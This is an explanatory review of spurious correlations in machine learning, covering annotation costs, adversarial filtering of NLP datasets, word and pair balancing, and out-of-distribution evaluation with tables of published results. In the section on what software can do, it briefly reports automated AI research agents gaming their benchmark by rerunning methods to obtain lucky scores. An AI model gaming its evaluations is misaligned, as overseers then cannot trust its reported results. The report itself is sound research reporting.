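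Revising examples by hand is slow. In pilot studies, workers spent about five minutes revising a review and four revising a sentence for natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, for a total of $10,778.14. The finished datasets contain 2,440 revised reviews and 9,064 revised sentence pairs, so each revision cost about 94 cents and, at the pilot pace, the writing took roughly 800 hours. These figures exclude the time of the researchers, who read every revised review over four weeks.

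Two workers also revised the same review quite differently. On average, both edited only 25.5% of the positions that either one edited, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. They may still have agreed about what the review said, since a review can be made positive in many ways. But the correlations that a rewrite breaks depend partly on who writes it.

### The cost of several rounds

A simple estimate of the total cost is

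total = R × (F + n × L),

where R is the number of rounds, F is the cost of searching, judging and checking in one round, n is the number of labels and L is the price of a label. Suppose F is $200 and the team buys 2,000 labels at 5 cents each (invented prices). One round then costs $300, and 40 rounds, about as many as the influenza genes allowed, cost $12,000. If only a specialist could do the labelling, at $5 a label, one round would cost $10,200 and 40 would cost $408,000.

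This assumes that a later round takes no more work than the first. On UrbanCars, however, labelling only one shortcut made the model rely more on the other, which is a reason to label all known shortcuts together. With k yes-or-no features there are 2ᵏ combinations for each answer, and the rare ones become much rarer as k grows.

Suppose there are two answers and k features, each feature matches the answer 95% of the time, and the features are otherwise independent. To find 50 examples of each answer in which every feature is misleading, the team has to look through about 2 × 50/0.05ᵏ examples.

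| Features | Groups | Share of each class where all mislead | Examples to look through | Labels | Cost at 5 cents a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 2,000 | 2,000 | $100 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25% | 40,000 | 80,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.0125% | 800,000 | 2,400,000 | $120,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.000625% | 16,000,000 | 64,000,000 | $3,200,000 |

A sensible team would label each feature after the first only on examples where the previous one was misleading. With three features, that would lower the cost from $120,000 to about $42,000. But the team would still need 800,000 examples, which is more than many datasets contain, so it may run out of data while it still has money for labeling.

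Balancing each feature separately takes far fewer groups than balancing every combination of features. The toxic comment benchmark labels eight identities and uses 16 overlapping groups, one for each pair of identity and answer, instead of 512. Ravuru and Srivastava do the same with the nine features that BERT used in natural language inference, which gives 54 groups instead of 1,536. However, examples in which several features point to the wrong answer at once may remain too rare to affect training.

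### Disagreement over what is spurious

The estimate treats judging as a fixed amount of work, as if a competent person would always reach the same answer. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia model, described by Zech and colleagues in 2018, that learned to detect a metal token on chest X-rays. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position helped the model predict how common the disease was. Bell and Wang give four possible objections to using the token: it is irrelevant to the disease, the model may fail at other hospitals, a doctor would not diagnose that way, and a wrong diagnosis could harm someone.

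These objections can lead to different decisions. If only the original hospitals will use the model, and their patients and procedures stay the same, the worry about other hospitals mostly disappears. But a doctor who wants a second opinion on a patient's lungs would still have good reason to reject the model.

Whether a feature is spurious can also depend on the class. Wang and colleagues found a neuron that responds to flowers, which are a core feature for daisies but a spurious one for monarch butterflies. Neuhaus and colleagues count a feature as harmful only if it can make the model predict the class when the object is absent. They point out that people use context too, so some reliance on it may be acceptable.

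In medicine, someone who misjudges a feature as spurious can remove useful information from a model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that forcing a model to ignore a feature can remove a real shortcut, suppress a legitimate difference between groups of patients, or do both. For example, if a disease looks different in men and women, a model that ignores sex may miss it more often in one group.

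### What software can do by 2026

Software now does much of the searching and labelling. A full run of Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, UNMASK, on natural language inference cost $9.54 in language-model fees, including $6.89 for rewriting examples. Its rules also sort the training data into groups, so nobody has to label the groups by hand. On toxic comments, last-layer retraining with these groups gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 59.0% for standard training and 70.1% in earlier work with hand-labelled groups. The rules covered six of the eight identities in the benchmark and missed "male" and "female".

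The savings don't guarantee a better model. On natural language inference, the same kind of retraining lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. A person also had to check the rewriting. In a sample of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the right label.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes what an image model relies on, tests the idea on new images and starts again if the explanation fails. A person chooses the model and the concept to investigate. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also used language models to grade the results of their fine-tuning method, which needs no labelled feature.

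AI agents can also look for the repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten unwanted behaviours in language models, such as sycophancy and deception. These behaviours are broader than single spurious features, but the agents follow a similar routine. They propose a training method, retrain the model, test it and try again. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 per behaviour, plus computing time for training.

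The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. People still selected the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one. Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. They also need supervision. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method to get a lucky score.

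### The step that still needs a person

Someone still has to decide which features the model may use, because software can get this wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest automatically flagging any feature whose heatmap falls mostly outside the object, but this would miss a blur or colour cast on the object itself. UNMASK mistakenly treated insults as a spurious sign of toxicity.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to replace the human judge. It used AI agents to score each internal feature of a chest X-ray model as core or spurious, then trained the model not to rely on the spurious ones. Worst-group accuracy reached its ceiling in this test, but the shortcut was the well-known correlation between chest tubes and collapsed lungs, so the agents may have known about it in advance.

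Better agents will probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they will still need to know what the model is for. The patient records behind the asthma rule, for instance, do not show whether an insurer or a hospital will use the model.

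## Balancing text datasets and losing useful signal

Between about 2018 and 2021, natural language processing researchers ran a version of the removal cycle on their field's standard datasets. They filtered out examples that models could solve with superficial clues and released harder datasets. Newer models soon solved those too, and the filtering started again. The filters removed whatever a simple model could solve easily, so nobody had to decide which features were spurious. But a simple model can also solve an example easily by using features that are relevant to the task.

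### Adversarial filtering

SWAG, a dataset from 2018, gives a model a video caption and asks which of four sentences comes next. One ending is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. Machine-written sentences have telltale habits, so the builders of SWAG chose the wrong endings by adversarial filtering. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, describe the procedure:

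1. Generate far more wrong endings than the dataset needs.
2. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Train classifiers on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, replace the wrong endings that the classifiers spot easily with others from the pool.
5. Repeat with a new split until the classifiers' accuracy settles. People then remove any wrong endings that sound right.

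People scored 88% on SWAG and the best early models scored below 60%, but BERT soon reached 86.7%. To find out how, Zellers and colleagues retrained it on altered versions of the dataset. With only the endings, it still scored 74.8%. With the words in those endings also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, while guessing would score 25%. The filter had failed because the language model that wrote the wrong endings was weak. When Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many endings they replaced.

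Zellers and colleagues then built HellaSwag with a better generator (OpenAI's original GPT) and with BERT as the filter. People scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. They extrapolated from earlier models and estimated that reaching human level would take a billion GPU-hours of training unless algorithms or hardware improved. Models reached 93% within about two years.

### AFLite

Adversarial filtering works only if a machine can generate replacement answers. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a lighter method, AFLite, that drops whole examples instead. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed it in detail. It works as follows:

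1. Train a large network on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the network to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the examples at random many times. For each split, train a linear classifier on one part and have it label the other.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these classifiers that labelled it correctly when it was not in their training part.
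4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided they are above a threshold.
5. Repeat on what is left. Stop when too few examples pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

If 18 of 20 classifiers label an example correctly, its score is 0.9, which makes it a candidate for removal at a threshold of 0.75. Repeating the filtering lowers accuracy further. On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset with about 550,000 training examples, RoBERTa's accuracy was 72.1% after filtering once with a single model and 62.6% after the full procedure.

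RoBERTa had scored 92.6% on the original SNLI. The filtered version kept only 92,000 training examples, but the smaller training set explains little of the fall in accuracy, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter had removed many of the clues in the wording.

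Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed examples that were simply easy. It probably also increased the share of ambiguous examples. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), which tested a modified AFLite with 18 models, concludes that examples on which annotators disagree are useful only if the scoring allows for more than one answer.

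### Rising scores

Schwartz and Stanovsky compiled two scores for each of six datasets built with adversarial filtering or a similar method. The first score is from around the time of the dataset's release, and the second is from a year or two later.

| Dataset | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% |
| ReCoRD | 47% | 94% |
| DROP (F1 score) | 47 | 88 |
| HellaSWAG | 47% | 93% |
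| αNLI | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% |

Dataset balancing has been described as an arms race, in which stricter filtering leads to larger models that find subtler correlations. But a model's score alone doesn't show whether it has found new shortcuts or become better at the task.

The evidence mostly suggests that BERT relied on shortcuts in SWAG, since it did well without being given the question. BERT trained on SWAG also scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which has the same format. Some of the drop from its SWAG score came from how-to articles, which SWAG does not contain.

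HellaSwag is a more mixed case. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested ten later models with and without the question, and on average 68% of their answers stayed the same. All ten could answer the same 18% of the questions without seeing them. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was given all four options to compare, it was right about 92% of the time with the question and 70% without it, so the question helped considerably, but most of the score did not depend on it.

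The wrong endings explain much of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, labelled 85.1% of the questions as having wrong options with utterly implausible wording. The original GPT wrote those options, and later models can recognise bad writing. This is a real ability, but HellaSwag was meant to measure common sense. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that the models had just memorised the answers, because many of the models' wrong answers also stayed the same without the question.

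WinoGrande held up better. Each question is about which of two things a sentence refers to, and the options are single words. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 58.9% with the sentence and 49.8% without it, about the 50% expected from guessing. The options alone didn't help the model, so the rise to 90% must have come from something in the sentences. That could be real understanding or a clue that this test can't detect.

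### The case against every word correlation

Gardner and colleagues extend the idea behind filtering to every correlation between a word and a label, counting them all as spurious. Their argument depends on the purpose of the dataset. They accept that a system for sorting film reviews should use the fact that "amazing" usually appears in positive ones, but they argue that a machine should not be able to succeed that way on a dataset meant to test whether it understands language.

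They also explain why such correlations are so hard to avoid. Suppose a person writing examples starts from a perfectly balanced source, but discards a share r of the examples in which a certain word appears with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share with the favoured label is

p = 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.2, p is about 0.556 instead of 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring p back to 0.5. It only makes the bias easier to detect, as the usual test statistic shows:

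z = (p − 0.5)/√(0.25/n),

where n is the number of examples with the word. With 100 examples, z is 1.1, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 it is 11.1, well above the value of about 5 needed for significance after correcting for the 28,000 different words in SNLI.

Even mild correlations affected models. Gardner and colleagues gave a classifier trained on SNLI one word at a time as its only input. The words most correlated with a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the words least correlated with it.

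Eisenstein objects to treating all these correlations alike. Those without a causal basis, like the one between "pizza" and good reviews, are more worrying because they often don't hold in other kinds of text.

### Balancing words, then pairs

Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that balancing single words removes too little, while balancing every combination of words removes everything. Their first example is a tiny set of reviews:

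| Training text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no word predicts the label by itself. A model could label all four pairs correctly by learning what the words mean or by memorising the pairs. If it has memorised that "very good" is positive, it will misread "not very good". It will also have to guess at "good" alone, which matches none of the memorised pairs. Removing this shortcut requires balancing pairs of words too, and the same argument then applies to longer phrases.

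The second example is the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Schwartz and Stanovsky balance the pairs by adding each input again with the opposite label.

| Input | Original label | Added label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original data is balanced for single inputs, but a model can still learn the function from it. With the added rows, every combination of inputs appears equally often with each label, so no model can do better than 50%. In general, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing all combinations of up to n words removes all the information the text carries about the label.

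The XOR example is weaker as a warning about real data. Balancing its pairs destroys the signal because each pair is the whole input, so balancing them means adding incorrectly labeled examples. In longer inputs, a pair can be balanced while the whole input remains informative. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of three inputs are 1. Any two inputs then give no information about the label, but all three determine it. Likewise, a dataset builder can balance "very good" by adding correctly labeled examples that contain "not very good". Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

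Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing is desirable. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves things out, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions sometimes fail, but a model trained on data that balanced them away would have no defaults to use when a text is incomplete. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do want to discourage as defaults. For other cases, they suggest training on more examples of negation and sarcasm, letting models decline to answer, and using fewer large training sets. The objection to balancing is strongest for training data. Gardner and colleagues were largely concerned with what a test should measure, and a test can leave out a useful default without removing it from a model.

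### Reweighting thousands of words

The claim that balancing words leaves pairs unbalanced has direct experimental support. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to balance thousands of words at once without adding or deleting text. They gave each example i a weight qᵢ and searched for weights that satisfy, for every word and every label,

(Σ qᵢ over examples with the word and the label)/(Σ qᵢ over examples with the word) = 1/(number of labels).

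Balancing a dataset may require extreme weights. In the SNLI training data, the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples. To balance this word alone across the three labels, those 13 examples need twice the total weight of the contradictions, so each must count, on average, about 364 times as much as a contradiction. This weighting also amplifies any other peculiarity of the 13 examples by the same factor.

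The table shows the average gap between how often each label occurs with a feature and how often it would if the feature carried no information about the label. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the QQP task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The figures for pairs come from 200 randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words in each dataset.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Words, before | Words, after | Pairs, before | Pairs, after |
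|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

In all three datasets, the gap shrank for words but grew for pairs. On a fourth dataset, MNLI, the method increased even the gap for words, from 0.022 to 0.084.

Serrano and colleagues then trained models on the reweighted data and compared their accuracy on examples where a word had its usual label with their accuracy on examples where it had a different one. RoBERTa still showed strong evidence of bias on SNLI and QQP, though weaker than before. On QNLI, the evidence was already weak, and it disappeared. Small networks with no pretraining showed strong bias on all three datasets, so RoBERTa's pretraining can't fully explain the bias.

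One possible cause is that models relearned the word correlations through the pairs. Another is that a model learns less from a few heavily weighted examples than from many varied ones. The test also has a weakness, because examples with unusual labels may be harder or more often mislabelled, which would lower even an unbiased model's accuracy on them. The researchers report the strength of the statistical evidence, which doesn't show how large the remaining bias was.

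Balancing pairs directly would be a much larger job, because the 3,866 SNLI words can form about 7.5 million pairs and the dataset has only 549,367 examples. Researchers can still balance the worst pairs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) used a language model to write new examples for a validation set. Of the examples containing "nobody is", 100% were contradictions in the original training data, compared with 50% in the new set.

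### When the model cannot do the task

Even a perfectly balanced dataset does not guarantee that a model will learn the task. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* with six artificial datasets of varying difficulty. They planted two shortcuts in each, one known and one hidden, and corrected for only the known one. The table shows results for four of the tasks, before and after a correction that gives less weight to training examples with the known shortcut. Reliance is the probability that BERT's answer agrees with the hidden shortcut, where 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means complete reliance. Accuracy is measured on test examples with neither shortcut.

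| Task | Reliance on hidden shortcut, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which list starts with the larger number? | 0.53 | 0.59 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Which list's first five numbers have the larger sum? | 0.61 | 0.90 | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Is either sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13? | 0.69 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Whom does a pronoun refer to? | 0.73 | 1.00 | 50.2% | 51.1% |

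As on UrbanCars, correcting for one shortcut made the model rely more on the other. The increase was small when BERT could do the task easily, but when it couldn't do the task at all, it relied almost entirely on the other shortcut.

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues planted only one shortcut, so correcting for it left no known shortcut to use. On the easiest task, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 95.5%. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, it stayed near 50% with all three correction methods. Removing shortcuts can lead a model to learn a skill it is capable of learning, but doesn't give it that capability. Which skills a model can learn depends on the model and the amount of data, as the later scores on WinoGrande's similar pronoun questions suggest.

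### Benefits of filtering

Filtering can still make models more reliable on new data, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that it removes some spurious correlations. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all of SNLI, on a random third of it, and on a third selected by AFLite with a milder setting than before. They tested each model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs whose hypotheses use only words from the premise. The HANS figures below cover cases where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

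| Test | All data | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: same words, any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS: an unbroken run of words from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS: a complete phrase or clause from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Questions that need world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |

The filtered data gave the best results on all three parts of HANS, although results on the last part varied widely between runs and two of the three scores were still below 50%. A random third of the data did better on world knowledge. Filtering also raised accuracy by 0.8 to 6.6 points across three rounds of Adversarial NLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples. For photographs, filtering was better than random selection but worse than keeping everything. On a set of unusual images, a classifier scored 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of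 ImageNet, 8.5% with a random 40% and 20.6% with the full dataset.

HANS scores can also exaggerate how much a model relies on shared words. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI and found that it got 56.2% of the cases with shared words right on HANS, but 93.6% of similar cases from MNLI. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a model can fail on HANS because it has not learned them.

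### Features a model needs

Joshi and colleagues distinguish irrelevant features from necessary but insufficient ones, such as "not", to explain why removing a feature sometimes does damage. Words shared by the premise and hypothesis are also necessary, because changing one often changes whether the hypothesis follows.

One experiment compared the words shared by a premise and hypothesis with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" added mostly to examples with the neutral label. For each feature, it first balanced the training data, then used INLP, the repeated projection method, to remove the feature from RoBERTa's activations. Removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Removing the information about shared words caused a large drop on examples where the words overlapped but the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, because the model needed that information to work out how the two sentences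 differed.

Balancing the data did less damage than removing a feature, because it keeps necessary features available and gives the model more examples of rare combinations, such as positive reviews that contain a negation. But a model trained on balanced data with many shared words did badly on examples with few shared words, where it needed other knowledge, for instance that someone who lives in northern Canada lives somewhere cold.

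After balancing, "!!" became much harder to detect in the model's activations, but shared words remained as easy to detect as before. A team that judged balancing by whether a probe could still find the feature would conclude that it had failed for shared words, even though a model that understood the sentences would also need to track which words they share.

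## Testing on data from outside the training distribution

A round of removal has worked if the model makes fewer mistakes where the removed feature is misleading and no more than before elsewhere. Checking this requires out-of-distribution data, and which failures a team can find depends on how it gets that data.

### Balanced and inverted test sets

A team with shortcut labels can select test examples so that the feature no longer predicts the answer, or predicts the wrong one. Suppose a bird classifier gets 95% of images right when the background matches the bird and 55% when it doesn't. If a share q of the test images have a matching background, its accuracy is

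q × 95% + (1 − q) × 55%.

The result is 93% with q = 0.95, as in the Waterbirds training data, 75% on a balanced test set (q = 0.5), and 57% on an inverted one (q = 0.05).

Müller and Berens used both kinds of test on their chest X-ray models, which were trained on data where the patient's sex usually matched the diagnosis. With standard training, the area under the ROC curve was 79% on the original test set, 79% on a balanced set and 46% on an inverted set. Without the inverted set, a team could have concluded that the model ignored sex. But results on an inverted set don't predict the error rate in ordinary use, because few hospitals would see such a reversal. Both kinds of set also need a label for the feature, so they can't expose a shortcut that nobody has identified.

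### Edited pairs and stress sets

Another option is to change one feature of an example and see whether the model's answer changes. If replacing the background changes the answer from "waterbird" to "landbird", the background affected the answer. Software can now make such edits in bulk. The pipeline in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) locates the object, traces its outline and uses an image generator to create four new backgrounds around it. The pipeline uses these images for training, but similar ones could serve as tests. For text, *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) notes that an earlier method of testing with edited examples required work by human experts.

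The test is reliable only if the generator leaves the bird intact when it edits the image, because damage to the bird can also change the model's answer. The test also finds no reliance on the background when a model gives the same wrong answer to both versions, even though the model has failed to recognise the bird.

Stress sets target one shortcut and make it as misleading as possible. *SpurAudio* (2026) does this for classifiers that learn a new kind of sound from one or five labelled recordings. In its hardest version, the background noise in a test recording matches the examples of a different class as often as possible. Accuracy fell from the ordinary test to the shifted test, and fell again in the hardest version. This steady decline is better evidence that the classifiers rely on the background than a single low score, which could have many causes. The decline does not show whether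 they rely on other shortcuts.

### New hospitals and other natural shifts

A team can also test its model on data from outside the training distribution. WILDS, a widely used collection of such tests, covers medical images, satellite images and text. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two ways new data can differ from the training data. In a diversity shift, the new data contains kinds of input the model has not seen, such as images from an unfamiliar scanner. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation from the training data weakens or reverses.

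A drop in accuracy at a new hospital doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because other differences between the hospitals can also lower accuracy. A good score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. If both the training hospital and the new one take most of their X-rays of collapsed lungs after inserting a chest tube, a model that detects tubes will do well at both. Testing on natural data still has the advantage that it can expose a shortcut nobody has thought of.

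### One gap for each feature

Worst-group accuracy can fail to show that a model has replaced one shortcut with another. In the invented example below, a bird classifier relies mainly on the background. After a team removes that shortcut, the classifier starts to rely on an object next to the bird.

| Test images | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both usual | 96% | 96% |
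| Only the background unusual | 62% | 91% |
| Only the object unusual | 90% | 63% |
| Both unusual | 60% | 60% |
| **Worst group, with labels for both** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Worst group, with background labels only** | **62%** | **89%** |

When the test images are labelled for both features, worst-group accuracy stays at 60%, so the removal seems to have had no effect. When they are labelled only for background, and 95% of them contain a usual object, it rises from 62% to 89%, which looks like a clear success. Neither figure shows that the model has swapped one shortcut for another.

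The remedy is to report a separate gap for each feature:

gap for feature j = accuracy with every feature usual − accuracy with only feature j unusual.

Here the background gap shrinks from 34 points to 5, while the object gap grows from 6 to 33. Li and colleagues reported a separate gap for each feature in their UrbanCars results. They also reported the gap for images in which both features are unusual, which is worth including too.

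Measuring a small gap takes many images. With 100 images in each group, the standard error of the gap between 96% and 91% is about 3.5 points, so a team could easily miss the gap. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 1,200 images per group.

### Choosing which model to keep

A training method produces different models depending on settings such as the learning rate, and a team has to choose one model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) shows how much the results depend on the data used to choose. Its experiments, called DomainBed, compared standard training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, each containing several "domains" such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain for testing, trained on the others and tried 20 random combinations of settings per method. Including repetitions,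 they trained 45,900 networks.

The table shows average accuracy on the hidden domains for three ways of choosing a model. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a specialised method designed to find features that relate to the label in the same way in every training domain. Colored MNIST is a set of digits whose colour predicts the label in two domains and the opposite label in a third.

| Data used to choose the model | Standard training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Standard training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
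|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no specialised method beat standard training by more than one point on average, regardless of how they chose the models. They think standard training did well because of a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning, which earlier comparisons had often lacked.

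Colored MNIST is the exception. When models were selected using test-domain images, IRM beat standard training by 11.7 points. The 20 IRM runs must therefore have included better models than the ones selected using training-domain scores. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports the same problem. Many of its models did well on shifted data but were not selected under a rule based on the training domain.

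Whether a team may use test-domain data to select a model depends on its situation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this valid for benchmarks. *Moment Alignment* (2025) describes it as more realistic, because few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from where it will be used. That is reasonable for a hospital that can label some of its own X-rays, but a company that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals can't label X-rays from all of them in advance. A 2026 study, *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, follows the stricter practice of keeping test-domain data out of model selection. It also runs its own standard training for comparison instead of using published scores.

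Shortcut labels in the validation data also affect which model is chosen. *Change is Hard* (2023) compares methods with these labels in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, and in neither. Without any shortcut labels, choosing by worst-group accuracy becomes choosing by worst-class accuracy. On Waterbirds, that would be accuracy on the kind of bird the model recognises less well, whatever its background. If the validation images have the same skew as the training images, a model that relies on the background can still score well.

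Tuning with group labels helps even standard training. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) tuned every method on Waterbirds validation images with group labels. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of up to 80.1%, compared with 60.0% in earlier work. Group DRO reached 85.7% and the best method 92.7%, so specialised methods still had an advantage, but a much smaller one than the earlier figure suggested. Much of the performance came from pretraining. Without it, standard training reached at most 23.5% and the best method 51.9%.

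Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that several later comparisons also suggest no specialised method consistently beats standard training on DomainBed or WILDS. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that Waterbirds is different because its spurious signal is simple and changes a lot between groups, which suits methods that use group labels. The shifts in DomainBed, by contrast, are subtler and involve many features at once.

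### When better models do better everywhere

Another explanation is that most of these benchmarks don't test for shortcuts. On many of them, the models that are most accurate on familiar data are also the most accurate on shifted data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the spurious correlations in these benchmarks change too little between the familiar and shifted data to do harm.

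Suppose the background predicts the bird 95% of the time in training, while a rule based on shape is right 80% of the time everywhere. If the background is still right 85% of the time in the new data, the background rule is more accurate there too. A researcher would see accuracy on the line and choose the shortcut. The ranking reverses only if the background is right less than 80% of the time in the new data. An earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states more generally that the spurious correlation has to reverse or become weak enough in the new data.

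Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found that most showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tended to have higher accuracy outside it. Their argument weakens the main DomainBed result as evidence about shortcuts. Standard training may have matched the specialised methods because six of the seven datasets gave those methods little to correct. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves noted that Colored MNIST was the only dataset in which the domain affects how images relate to labels. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for data from events that disrupt the usual correlations, such as a pandemic.

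Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues then looked for failures hidden inside the benchmark averages. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data.
2. Record which of the shifted examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of those examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on familiar data.
4. Check the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

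Researchers trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four sources and tested them on X-rays from a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar sources and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 test images, it was −0.60, so models that did better on the familiar sources tended to do worse on this subset, which contained most of the new X-rays. The researchers also found subsets with a clearly negative correlation in other datasets. These made up about half of a set of online comments and 40% of the tissue images from one hospital in WILDS, but only about 6% of a set of sketches.

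A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so it needs controls. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The negative correlation also held for models that were not used in the search, so it reflects something about the images and their labels, though not necessarily a shortcut. Hospitals may label the same condition differently, and a model that learned one hospital's rules well would then make more errors at another. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the two accuracies move in opposite directions.

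### Adding a second hospital

Adding a new hospital's data to the training set, an obvious response when a model fails there, can lower the model's worst-group accuracy. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one model on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both models on both collections. They grouped patients by hospital and by whether they had the condition. Adding the second hospital lowered accuracy for the worst group in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data.

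Combining the collections had created a new spurious feature. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the X-rays from one collection and 1.3% of those from another, so recognising the source helped a network predict the disease. A network could tell which of the four collections an X-ray came from 73% of the time, even from a central patch of 8×8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whose hospital was a correct clue to their diagnosis and fell for those whose hospital was a misleading one.

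Balancing the data often helped. Compton and colleagues discarded X-rays, mostly of patients without the disease, until the disease was equally common in both collections. This improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had hurt, but only 33 of those then did better than training on one hospital. Balancing also worsened the result in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discards so much data. With the two pneumonia rates above and collections of these sizes, balancing would mean discarding about 91,000 of 113,000 X-rays.

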